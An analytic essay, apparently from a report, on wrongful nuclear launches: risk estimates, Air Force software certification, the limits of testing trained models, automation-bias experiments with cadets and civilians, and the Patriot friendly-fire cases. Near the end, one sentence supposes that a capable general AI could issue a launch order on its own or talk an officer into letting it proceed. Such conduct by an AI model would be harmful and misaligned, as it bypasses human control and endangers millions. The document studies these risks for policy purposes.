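A range of 0.0002 to 0.07 is arguably wide enough to support almost any policy. Forecasts based on judgement can vary even more. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who in March 2022 estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month. Their answers ranged from 0.000000005 per cent to 0.02 per cent, a factor of about four million. At three workshops held for the study in 2024, 36 nuclear specialists, forecasters and others estimated how specific crises would escalate, and the study again found extraordinary uncertainty. It attributes this mainly to deep disagreement about how escalation works, not to faults in forecasting as a method.

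A precise figure may also do harm. An official who hears "once in 20,000 years" might approve a system without noticing that the figure holds only if two sensors never share a fault.

One argument for estimating the chance of a wrongful launch is that leaders will think in probabilities whether or not anyone models them. The Carnegie Endowment cites former secretary of state Antony Blinken, who said that a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use from 5 to 15 per cent would be extremely serious. Some choices also require at least a rough comparison of the sizes of opposing effects. Baum points out that keeping missiles on high alert may deter an attack but may also make a mistaken launch more likely. A government needs to compare these effects to judge which alert level is safer.

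A model can rank designs even when it cannot give a reliable estimate of how often wrongful launches would occur. In the worked example, people stop 99 of every 100 launches that false alarms would otherwise cause. Removing them makes wrongful launches 100 times as frequent, whatever the false alarm rate is, because an error in that rate changes the estimates for both designs by the same factor.

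Barrett and colleagues tested two policies in this way. In the first, missile submarines stay far from the other country's coast, which gives leaders more time. In the second, a country keeps its forces on lower alert half the time, without letting the other side know when. The figures are median yearly chances of inadvertent war.

| Policy | Launch possible in calm and crisis | Launch possible only in a crisis |
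|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Moving the submarines is the better option in both columns, although the estimated size of the risk differs between them. This result depends on assumptions that both columns share, such as that each country believes the other's submarines have really moved.

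The same approach can test the case for automated launch, which may deter some attacks but adds wrongful launches. In the worked example with common-cause failure, replacing people with software adds about 0.05 wrongful launches a year. The rate of real attacks in the example is only 0.001 a year, so even software that deterred all of them would cause about 50 wrongful launches for each attack it prevented. Without common-cause failure, the software would add about as many wrongful launches as the attacks it could at best prevent. To reverse the result in the first case, a defender of the system would have to argue that it prevents at least one attack every 20 years, or that far fewer false alarms trigger both sensors.

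Two designs are much harder to rank when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the choice is between people who launch on warning and a fully automatic version of Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact before launching. In the worked example, the people would launch wrongly about once in 2,000 years. The automatic system is safer if it launches wrongly less often than that, but reasonable guesses of its error rate fall both above and below that figure, because nobody has good data on how often a stray explosion would also cut the communication links. The calculation therefore can't establish which design is safer, but it gives the error rate that the supplier would have to prove the automatic system stays below.

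Governments have done little of this work, at least in public. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that before adding AI to NC3, the United States should compare it with simpler technology or changes in doctrine or organisation that might bring the same benefit at lower risk. This comparison requires a fault tree for each option, with a range for every input and a note of which inputs would have to change to reverse the ranking.

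## Testing and certifying launch software

A supplier of automatic launch software would need a way to prove that the software launches wrongly less than once in 2,000 years, which is how often the people in the worked example do. The US Air Force publishes much of its procedure for certifying nuclear weapon software, and this is the best public guide to how a military attempts such a proof.

### The four surety standards

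The Pentagon uses "surety" to mean the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards. They call for measures to prevent:

1. a nuclear explosion when a weapon is in an accident or a crew jettisons it;
2. deliberate arming or launch, except on an emergency war order or at the direction of a competent authority;
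3. inadvertent arming or launch, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. unauthorised access or action, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised launch of a weapon.

The reference to digital means is the main change from the older text, whose fourth standard required only adequate security. An official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* said the earlier standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

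The 2024 instruction defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance, and gives no maximum rate for any of the four. Accidental detonation does have numerical limits, which Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set in 1968 at one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident.

The four standards guard against unauthorised launches, so a launch that a president validly orders because of a false alarm breaks none of them. An assessor of launch software has to consider both kinds of launch.

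### From requirement to certificate

The Air Force turns the standards into design rules in *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), now DAFMAN 91-119 (formerly AFMAN 91-119). The manual mainly covers critical signals, the messages that authorise, arm, launch or release a weapon, or make it safe again.

Any signal that brings a weapon closer to use must begin with an action by an authorised person. Software may send the irreversible launch command automatically, but only after two separate human confirmations that nobody could give by accident. A single action must be enough to cancel, and the software must treat any unrecoverable failure as a cancellation. The manual also advises against any design that arms a weapon unless an operator intervenes.

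Perimeter is contrary to this advice, because losing contact brings a launch closer. The reported Minuteman fallback, in which one crew's vote takes effect unless another centre blocks it, also fits the advice badly, though that design is decades older than the advice's current text.

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), last updated in March 2026, sets out the steps to certification:

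1. The programme manager describes the new system or change in an impact statement and estimates what it could affect.
2. The offices responsible for certification decide what the manager has to prove, and the manager turns this into a detailed plan.
3. Developers write the software. They trace every safety requirement down to the smallest unit of code, and every critical signal from the person who starts it to the weapon.
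4. Where the software could affect critical signals, an independent team checks it.
5. The Air Force Safety Center certifies that the design is safe, while other offices check that it is compatible with the weapon and approve the safety rules and technical instructions.
6. The first unit to use the system trains its crews and passes an inspection. The item then goes on a master list, and units may use only certified items in nuclear operations.

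The most demanding check in step 4 is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. It applies to software that starts, alters or validates a critical signal, and to anything that shares memory with such software. The team doing the analysis must be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developers. Its members can't join the development team for at least three years afterwards, and they keep their test methods secret from the developers. They look for sabotage as well as honest mistakes. Finally, they rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developers delivered.

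When developers change software that needed a cross-check, the team must analyse the altered lines and every component that exchanges data with the software. Moving an unchanged program to a different processor also requires a new check. Updates that should not affect critical signals get a lighter retest. Developers are not allowed to send updates to critical software directly to users.

An assessor should ask which edition of the software manual a supplier has followed. The manual dates from March 2020, was amended in August 2022, and still quotes the older standards. Under the 2024 instruction, changes to the standards take effect only after the services revise their own rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) implements that instruction but still cites a Pentagon manual from 2014. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety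 Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), staff were rewriting the software manual in June 2025 and expected to publish it that year. No newer edition appears to have followed.

The manual also covers only part of the launch chain. It applies to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch or monitor a weapon, which excludes satellite or radar software used only to inform a president. A classified directive covers nuclear command and control. Yet all five main false alarms began in the warning stage. A program that turned radar data directly into a launch order would presumably come under the manual, but it would break the rule that such signals begin with a person.

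### Safeguards around the software

Two-person control prevents anyone from working alone on a weapon. A superseded Air Force instruction describes "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. They must be certified under a programme that screens for reliability. The 2024 instruction also bars people with access to the most sensitive information about a weapon's vulnerabilities from these teams.

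A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a crew holding a weapon from arming it without the code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons assigned to NATO. Under related precautions in the software manual, a program must not store a ready-made copy of the signal that prepares a weapon for use. It may assemble the signal only after an operator acts, and it must erase authorisation codes once it has sent them.

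Environmental sensing devices built into the weapon keep it from arming until they measure conditions that normally occur only in flight, such as the sustained acceleration of a missile. A warhead in a burning truck or a dropped crate never meets those conditions. The Energy Department is responsible for warhead design, but its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) calls for both the Energy and Defense departments to judge the surety of each weapon.

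These safeguards protect much less against mistakes by launch software, because none of the devices detects whether an attack is happening. A missile launched in error still flies, so the sensing devices work as designed and let its warhead arm. Software with launch authority must hold the codes or be able to release them, and Perimeter's command rockets reportedly broadcast them. Two officers outside the software can still refuse to launch, but only if the system is designed to wait for them.

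### What failure-free years can prove

If a system launches wrongly at a constant rate of r times a year, the chance of no wrongful launch in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. After n years without a wrongful launch, an assessor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly rate is below about 3/n.

| Yearly rate that the supplier has to stay below | Failure-free years needed |
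|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 2,000 (the people in the worked example) | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A single failure during the test raises the last figure to about 47,000 years. By most accounts, Perimeter has been off nearly all the time since it entered service in 1985. Even if it had been on throughout, its record would show only that its failure rate is below about 7 per cent a year.

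Manufacturers often shorten such tests by running many copies. A thousand copies running for 30 years would give 30,000 system-years. But copies of a launch program connected to the same satellites would all receive the same data, including the same glint of sunlight on the same night, so they would provide little more evidence than one copy. Simulation can produce 30,000 years of data quickly, but the result applies to the simulated world.

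In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test whether aircraft software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testing with one computer would take over a million years, and testing with 10,000 would still take more than a century.

Butler and Finelli argued that having separate teams write programs that vote on the result would not avoid this problem. The benefit depends on the programs failing independently, which would take just as long to prove. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had reported supporting evidence in 1986, from tests of 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than independent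 failures would explain, because programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor starts with almost no knowledge of a program and sees it run for T years without failing, the chance that it will run for another t years without failing is about T/(T + t). For example, after 30 years without a failure, the chance of another 30 is about 50%. Stronger claims need strong evidence from sources other than testing.

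In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 how to combine such a proof with testing. Suppose a complex program wrongly approves a launch in 1 of 1,000 false alarms, and a second program is so simple that engineers put the chance of any fault in it at 1 in 100. If both must approve, the chance of a wrongful launch per false alarm is at most about 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is safe here because the second program can fail along with the first only if it has a fault. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs is not safe, because Knight and Leveson's experiment found that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. The 1 in 100,000 figure also requires both programs to have the right specification.

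The 1993 limit on testing still applies, though for small programs engineers no longer have to rely on testing alone. Testing is still good at exposing bad software. If a launch program would wrongly order a launch once a year on average, engineers who ran it on live data, disconnected from weapons, would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error within three years.

### Meeting the wrong specification

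Engineers verify a program by checking it against its specification, and validate the specification by checking it against real-world conditions. A proof like the one for seL4 is verification, and most of the Air Force's cross-check is too, since the team derives its goals from the written requirements. If the requirements omit something, the tests may well omit it too.

Software can meet its specification and still contribute to an accident, as it did when an Airbus A320 crashed at Warsaw in September 1993. The specification allowed the wing spoilers, which help an aircraft to stop, to open only when the aircraft was on the ground. The software inferred this from the weight on both main landing gear legs or from the speed of the wheels. In rain and a shifting wind, the aircraft touched down on one side first and its wheels did not spin up. The spoilers stayed shut for about nine seconds,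 the aircraft overran the runway, and two people died. The weather and the crew's approach also contributed.

Launch software has to infer an enemy attack from much less direct evidence than aircraft software uses to detect a landing. Weight on the wheels is nearly equivalent to having landed, but a flash, a ground shock and loss of contact with headquarters could all result from an accident with one of the state's own weapons.

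Changes in the outside world can also make a correct specification wrong, even if the software stays the same. Engineers who wrote rules for classifying rockets in 1990 would probably not have allowed for boosters that fly back and land. SpaceX first landed one on an orbital mission in 2015. The Air Force's procedure starts when someone changes a system or how a unit uses it, not when the outside world changes, so reviewers would have to notice such a change during the periodic reviews that the 2024 instruction requires.

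### What carries over to trained models

A trained model has no full written specification, because engineers supply examples instead of rules. Some of the Air Force's procedure would still work for such a model. An independent team can check who supplied the training data, confirm that the installed model is the one it tested, and look for sabotage. The ban on programs that modify their own instructions would presumably rule out a model that keeps learning in service.

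Other parts of the manual are hard to apply to neural networks. The Department of the Air Force counts data files and external parameters as software, so the numbers inside a model would presumably count too. Under the manual, an independent team should be able to read and audit all source code, but nobody can read millions of learned numbers and tell which ones carry out which requirement. The preferred test for unused code is to check that every statement runs. In a typical neural network, almost any single input runs all the code, so this test shows very little about what the network has learned. Retraining can change every number at once, so testers can't limit retesting to the parts that changed.

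The lack of data from real attacks is a deeper problem, because engineers have to rely on simulators. If they use the same simulator to train and test a model, the model can score perfectly by learning the simulator's quirks.

Inputs unlike the training data can produce confident errors. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune made images that were unrecognisable to people, but leading image classifiers labelled them as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. The Thule radar system, a much simpler machine, made the same kind of error when it reported the moon as a missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Engineers can add a detector for unusual inputs, but it might also flag a real attack, which would be unusual too.

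The 3/n bound assumes that future conditions resemble the tested ones, but an enemy trying to deceive a model will look for inputs unlike those tested. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a plastic turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle from nearly every angle. Independent sensors make deception harder, but even a million correct answers on ordinary data give no bound on how often a model fails when someone is trying to fool it.

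Researchers have made some progress in using mathematical proof to check neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 processing units, and each proof covered every input in a stated range. An engineer can write such a property for two aircraft with known positions and speeds, but nobody has an equivalent formula for whether an attack is real.

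### The case that AI could reduce false alarms

Trained models could still help check whether a warning is false, and fewer false alarms would mean fewer occasions to launch by mistake. A model that recognised sunlight on clouds or a falling rocket body could have helped in several of the historical cases. Northrop Grumman's work on filtering out false missile tracks has a similar aim.

How much a filter helps depends on which alarms it removes. In the worked example with common-cause failure, automatic launch led to 0.051 wrongful launches a year. A filter that removed nine in ten false alarms of every kind would cut that rate to about 0.005. If it removed nine in ten of the false alarms that occur on only one sensor but none of those that occur on both, the rate would fall only to about 0.050. The easiest alarms to filter out are probably the ones that checking a second sensor would rule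 out anyway.

False alarms are also easier to test for than missed attacks. There has been no nuclear missile attack since warning systems began, so every recorded alarm is a real example of a false one. Suppose engineers ran a filter on the data behind all 3,703 routine conferences that American officers held in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and it correctly dismissed every one. By the 3/n rule, those 18 months without an error would still be consistent with a rate of up to two errors a year. Decades of recordings would lower that limit. But a program that always reported "no attack" would also get a perfect score, and only simulated attacks could show that it was useless.

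The Federation of American Scientists found no agreed measures for judging AI in NC3. Such measures would have to report false alarms and missed attacks separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide the missed attacks. The Federation also advises comparing AI with simpler options. For example, a short program could compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor feeds, as Strategic Air Command's officers had to do after June 1980, and engineers could read every line of its code.

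The amount of proof needed for the model is affected by what it is allowed to do. If it can only add a note of doubt to a warning that officers still see in full, its worst likely error is to make them hesitate during a real attack. If it can delete warnings, one undetected fault could hide an attack from everyone. If its approval counts as confirmation, an error could help cause a wrongful launch, and the supplier again needs evidence of thousands of years without failure.

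## Judging whether human control is real

People caught every false alarm in the public record, so most writers who favour more software in the launch chain still want a person in it. But a person can be included without having real control. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years' experience with the US Army's Patriot air defence system, much of it as an engineering psychologist. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such systems but never clearly defined it. In his experience, officials would say they had met the requirement when human control amounted to little more than "a warm body" at the console.

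An assessor can apply five tests to each person who is supposed to be able to stop a launch:

1. **Time.** Can the person complete at least one real check before having to act?
2. **Independent information.** Does the person have evidence that did not pass through the software being checked?
3. **Training to doubt.** Has the person practised cases in which the machine is wrong and the right answer is to refuse?
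4. **Authority to refuse.** Can the person say no without a superior's permission, and does that stop the launch?
5. **No launch by default.** If the person does nothing, does the launch stay blocked?

Passing four of the five may not be enough. For example, an officer with an hour to decide could still miss a mistake in what the software displays if they have no other source of information.

### A leader with a few minutes

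An American president has full authority to refuse to launch, and if he gives no order, nothing launches. But he may have 15 minutes to decide or almost none, and the conference call and the briefing on strike options use up some of that time. It is therefore more useful to list the checks, and ask which ones someone could finish and report to him before he has to choose, than to count the minutes.

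It is harder to judge whether the president has independent information. If the officers who brief him all rely on the same merged display, asking more of them doesn't give him an independent check. He needs someone on the call with a direct feed from the sensors, as the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command had in 1979. Training is another weak point, because a president comes to the job as a politician and may never have taken part in a realistic false-alarm exercise.

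The default is different once a Russian leader has switched on Perimeter, because silence from him and the General Staff after a nuclear explosion is then one of the conditions for passing launch authority to the bunker crew.

### A launch crew

A Minuteman crew can check that an order is genuine, but it has no satellite or radar data to confirm that an attack is happening. If a president orders a launch because of a false alarm, the launch will be wrongful even if every crew does its job perfectly.

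Crews practise carrying out valid orders quickly and exactly because deterrence depends on it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

A crew can still refuse by not turning its keys, but one refusal does not stop the squadron from launching. Votes from two of the five control centres are enough to launch the missiles, so at least four crews have to refuse to prevent it. If each crew independently had an even chance of refusing, four or more would do so only 19 per cent of the time. Under the reported single-vote fallback, even four refusals would not be enough unless one of those crews also sent an inhibit command.

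If the accounts are right, the officers in Perimeter's bunker have a real veto, because nothing launches unless they act. But their evidence is mainly the system's own sensor readings and a dead communication link, so they can't call anyone who might know better.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

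Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to test how people use advice in a military task. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, did five practice rounds, and then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and the person could change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

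People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

However, changing an answer is not always a mistake. Respondents averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. The curve is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of whose reliance is mistaken.

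Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to measuring the mistake itself in *What is Human in Judgment?* In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592).

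Those percentages probably understate how often wrong advice succeeds. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 AI trials in total. The 516 therefore seem to include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong AI advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that 8.3 per cent of cadets' answers (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent of civilians' (15.0 to 21.3) changed to match that advice.

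In the worked example with common-cause failure, people stopped 99 of every 100 wrongful launches and the 30-year risk was 1.5 per cent. If they instead accepted 8.3 per cent of the machine's false alarms, the risk would be about 12 per cent. This is an illustration, since nobody has measured this rate among nuclear officers responding to a real warning.

### How far the results carry over

Horowitz and Kahn defended using civilians by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The West Point result weakens that argument, because the cadets made about half as many of the errors. Civilian surveys may therefore exaggerate the problem among officers.

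But the comparison does not establish that military training made the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers from one course, 45 per cent of those invited. They were also better at the task before the main test began, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences and say they cannot prove the cause. They also call for similar tests of older officers and other ranks.

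The experiments differed from a warning centre in other ways that could make officers do worse than the cadets. Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer usually sees the software's answer first. The experiments did not measure errors of omission. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. In the experiment, that description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-placed trust. Certified nuclear software would always come with that description.

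Reliable software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Today's warning officers have seen many false alarms and have reason to doubt the next one. If a filter removed nearly all of them, officers would not get that experience, and the few false alarms that got through would reach people who had learned to trust the system.

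### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a target was unlikely to be friendly.

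The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles by American Patriot units in Iraq over 30 days, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The units also engaged two friendly aircraft by mistake. That is about one mistake per 20,000 flights, which might look excellent in a test report, but it is 18 per cent of the units' 11 engagements. As with nuclear warnings, a low error rate produces a large share of false alarms when real attacks are rare.

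Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had fired in self-defence. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" and links this to the battery's communications equipment. "Autonomous" probably means that the battery was cut off from headquarters, because a crew did decide to fire.

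That crew had about a minute to decide. It had the authority to hold fire, but little information independent of the system. The British board of inquiry found that the crew was fully trained, but had been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The F/A-18 was lost because an order meant only to prepare launchers caused one to fire by default. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any missile was fired. Then radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker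 found the F/A-18.

Anyone assessing launch software should look for the same trap: an order that sounds like preparation but removes the last barrier to launch. The order to activate Perimeter is an obvious one to check first.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, which Hawley thought unjust because the crews had done what the Army had taught them. Hawley had warned of this kind of accident in a 1992 paper. In 2004 a general asked his laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this, and that a poorly trained crew in effect leaves the system fully automatic. Nuclear warning officers may go an entire career without a real attack.

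The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley still saw similar mistakes in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Patriot cases and the West Point experiment are compatible if the content of training matters more than the amount, since rote drills can make people accept a machine's answer faster.

### Software that acts before the decision

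Software can shape a nuclear decision without any authority to launch, for example by selecting what people see. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces identify targets. With it, 20 people reportedly matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. With about a hundredth as many people looking at the material, fewer might notice something the software left out.

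Software can also rank options. If a program lists three strikes in order of preference, a leader with four minutes to decide may spend them comparing the strikes and never consider waiting. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automated systems could narrow a leader's options and make escalation harder to manage.

A third use is to predict an attack before any launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles on the ground by cyber attack, sabotage or air strikes. The article links these operations with Rhombus, a company that sells AI predictions. Rhombus's software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate.

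That is 78 per cent, or about 19 wrong predictions a day. Even a much higher figure would be little evidence that the program could predict nuclear attacks, because a program that never predicted one would have a perfect record, as with the warning filters in the previous section.

Before a launch, there is also no rocket plume, radar echo or explosion to check a prediction against. A mistaken prediction may even help bring about what it predicted, if the state raises its alert and the rival responds by preparing its own missiles.

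The evidence that nuclear forces use AI in these ways is uneven. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. Most of the other evidence comes from contracts, procurement notices and companies' own claims.

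| Claim | Evidence | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Command uses AI to interpret large amounts of data | Its commander's statement, quoted by the Arms Control Association | Which programs, and whether any of them informs a launch decision |
| The Pentagon wants software that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data on missile threats | A published request to companies | That the software works, or that nuclear commanders will rely on it |
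| Rhombus predictions inform American nuclear planning | A $200 million Air Force contract for AI in strategic decisions, reported by The New Republic | The nuclear use itself |
| Rhombus helped to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan | The company's officials, who say it recognised that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation | Whether any government changed course because of it |

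Shanahan adds that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure helps most if leaders have learned before the crisis what each program tends to get wrong.

### The case for more processing

Better software could also strengthen human control. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, properly used, can process warnings faster, prevent accidents and leave more time to decide. Agahi suggests using AI to spot unusual patterns in readings that point to a broken sensor, which would have helped in June 1980.

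The model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler gives a rough idea of how much extra minutes would help. Under its central assumption that an alarm takes 3.5 minutes to check on average, 24 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved after 5 minutes, but only 10 per cent after 8. Software that saved those three minutes would therefore more than halve the share of false alarms still unresolved when a leader had to decide.

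Quicker software gives the leader more time to decide only if planners don't shorten the schedule to match. The Arms Control Association warns that faster processing allows a faster pace of operations, which may weaken human oversight of decisions and of the plans behind them.

People also make fatal mistakes without a machine's help, sometimes because they reject that help. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Hawley likewise thinks a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling every shot.

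These cases are a good reason not to teach people simply to distrust software. They support automated launch less strongly, because the Patriot and Vincennes crews had to fire within minutes or risk being hit, while a state with submarines at sea can usually wait for better evidence.

### Designing a usable refusal

A display should show how uncertain an assessment is and why, for example "one infrared sensor, no radar confirmation yet", rather than give a single confidence figure like Thule's 99.9 per cent. Better explanations alone are not enough. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple, or too hard to follow, made misplaced trust more likely. The measures that worked best got people to check the output for themselves.

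To do that, officers need sensor data that bypasses the program they are checking. Nobody can read raw radar signals in a crisis, so in practice each sensor needs a separate, simpler display and staff who use it often enough to know what normal readings look like. Where time allows, an officer could also record a judgement from those displays before seeing the software's conclusion. This takes seconds that a state relying on launch on warning may be reluctant to give up.

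Any list of options should include waiting and show how long that option remains open. Orders that raise readiness should never cause a launch, whatever mode the equipment is in. A lost link or an unanswered prompt should not cause one either. A system meant to retaliate after a decapitation strike cannot fully meet this last condition, so its designers should at least ensure that silence only passes the decision to another person.

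Operators also need practice in refusing. Hawley recommends training them on "tough cases" that stretch their understanding, and keeping them in the job long enough to become expert, which ordinary Army postings prevented. For a warning centre, instructors could mix convincing simulations of false alarms and real attacks, without telling the officers which is which, and count how often they accept a false alarm or dismiss a real attack. Leaders and their advisers should take part, because a crew that knows only how to authenticate an order cannot correct a mistake made higher in the chain of command.

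Officers would have to reject about 300 simulated false attacks in a row before an assessor could say with 95 per cent confidence, using the 3/n rule, that they accept fewer than 1 in 100. That result would apply only to attacks like the simulated ones and to officers who know they may be in an exercise. The simulator also has to be physically separate from the live warning system, or a drill could cause a false alarm, as NORAD's test did in 1979.

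## When specialised launch software is more dangerous than general AI

People who worry about AI starting a nuclear war usually have in mind general systems such as ChatGPT. Yet a fully automatic Perimeter would have needed little more than some sensor thresholds and a test for a dead communication link, and it could have launched the Soviet arsenal by itself. The argument that the simpler system can be the more dangerous one has four steps:

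1. The danger from a system depends on what its errors can cause, how directly its output becomes action, and whether anyone can stop that action in time.
2. Breadth of ability, meaning the number of different tasks a system can do, is none of these.
3. A state can give launch authority to a simple program and withhold it from a very capable one.
4. So a simple program with launch authority can be more dangerous than a far more capable system without it.

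"Dangerous" refers here only to wrongful launches. General AI could do serious harm in many other ways, which the argument leaves out.

Specialised launch software can be more dangerous than general-purpose AI, and a rule that applied only to general-purpose AI would not cover it. Assessors still need to consider how broad a system's abilities are, because a system that can write software and persuade people might find its own way to issue a launch order, or talk the officer who was supposed to stop it into letting it proceed. Most of the disagreement is about how likely that is.

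### An illustrative comparison

Suppose a launch program makes 0.05 wrong launch decisions a year, close to the fault tree's result for automatic launch with a common-cause failure, and carries out all of them. Suppose also that a general assistant in the same defence ministry makes 100 serious errors a year, mostly in work unrelated to nuclear weapons. One in 10,000 of the assistant's errors would lead to a launch order if nobody stopped it, and people fail to stop 1 in 100 of those.

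| | Launch program | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors a year | 0.05 | 100 |
| Share that leads towards a launch | All | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of those that nobody stops | All | 1 in 100 |
| Wrongful launches a year | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The launch program causes 500 times as many wrongful launches as the assistant, even though the assistant makes 2,000 times as many errors. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one wrongful launch is 78 per cent with the program and 0.3 per cent with the assistant.

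Every figure in the table is invented, so it matters how much each would have to change to alter the result. If 1 in 20 of the assistant's errors led towards an order, it would cause 100 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 0.05 wrongful launches a year, the same as the program. If people stopped none of the assistant's errors but the other figures stayed the same, the program would still be five times as dangerous. Smaller changes to both figures can also make the two systems equally dangerous, as when 1 error in 500 leads towards an order and people miss 1 in 4 of those.

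The figure can jump from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 without any change in the assistant. If the ministry moves it from office work to writing the summary that officers read during a missile warning, a large share of its errors will then concern whether an attack is under way.

### What narrowness adds

The comparison counts errors without asking what kind they are. Specialised software has some characteristic ones, which come from how little it takes in.

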